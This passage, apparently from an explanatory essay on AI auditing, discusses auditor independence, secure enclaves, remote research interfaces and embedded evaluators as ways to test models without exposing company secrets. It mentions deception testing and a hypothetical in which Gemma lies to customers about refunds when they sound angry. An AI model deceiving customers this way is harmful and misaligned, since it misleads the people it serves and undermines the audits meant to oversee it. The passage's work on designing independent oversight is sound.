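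The auditors also complain that they depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. METR wrote in its report that its team worried about discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. The investigators stand by their conclusions. But a firm hoping for next year's contract would probably feel the same pressure, since even a team that took no fee felt it.

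Brundage and colleagues would deal with this partly by changing how auditors are paid. They say an auditor's fee should not depend on the result, but they don't think that is enough, because the auditor may still fear losing later work or access. They want the industry to move towards audits that the audited company doesn't pay for directly. They also want auditors to draw negative conclusions when a company withholds something without a good reason, as financial auditors may do. An auditor who couldn't see the airline's test results would then say so in the conclusion, and the airline would have to explain why.

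The companies' case is weaker when the weights are released. Google can't object that an auditor might steal Gemma's weights, since anyone can download them. The training data, internal tests and records of decisions remain private, and a company can have good reasons to protect those too. But some of them would take little effort to share. A summary of Google's deception tests on Gemma would take less staff time than hosting visitors for six days, and the journalist would learn more from it than from any feature page.

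### Enclaves, remote interfaces and embedded evaluators

Several arrangements give auditors more than a dashboard without exposing the company's secrets. One is a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip where a program can run without the computer's owner seeing inside. The developer supplies the model, the auditor supplies the test questions, and neither sees the other's input. Only the agreed results come out. This also protects the auditor, because the developer can't learn the questions in advance.

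Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Everyone has to be online at the same time, which is difficult when an evaluation lasts for weeks. An enclave suits a test whose form both sides have agreed in advance, such as running 2,000 refund questions and returning the share of false answers, but an auditor who wants to follow up a strange result with a different test has to negotiate what further output the enclave may release.

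Remote research interfaces are better for that kind of exploration. They can give auditors the "de facto white-box" access described in the previous section by letting them send code or requests that read activations, calculate gradients or fine-tune a copy, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. NDIF already offers something similar for large released models.

If an auditor tests a model on an ordinary server, the developer could log every request and work out what the auditor suspects. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that stop the developer from observing or influencing the tests. For the most sensitive documents, they suggest methods from company mergers, where a few people read confidential files in a closed room and take no part in decisions that could exploit what they learned.

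Embedded evaluators would see the most. They would work inside the company for long periods, as the SAFE AI Act proposes for government staff, and could follow a model from training to release. They could notice things that no one would think to include in a list of seven questions, such as a test that the team quietly dropped. If something went wrong, they also wouldn't lose time negotiating terms while the evidence became outdated.

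The same closeness threatens their independence. Evaluators who share an office with the engineers may adopt their assumptions, and some may hope to work for the company later. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. Public funding removes evaluators' financial dependence on the company, but it may make them more dependent on the government of the day. Governments have their own interests too; CAISI, for example, has instructions to examine Chinese models.

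Waiting periods before an evaluator can join the company, and public registers of financial ties, would help with personal conflicts of interest, but outsiders would still have to take an embedded evaluator's findings on trust. Released weights partly solve this problem. If the evaluator reported that Gemma lies about refunds when a customer sounds angry, and the company let the test prompts be published, anyone could run them on the downloaded weights and count the lies. For a closed model, outsiders would need the company's permission to repeat the test with the same version and settings.
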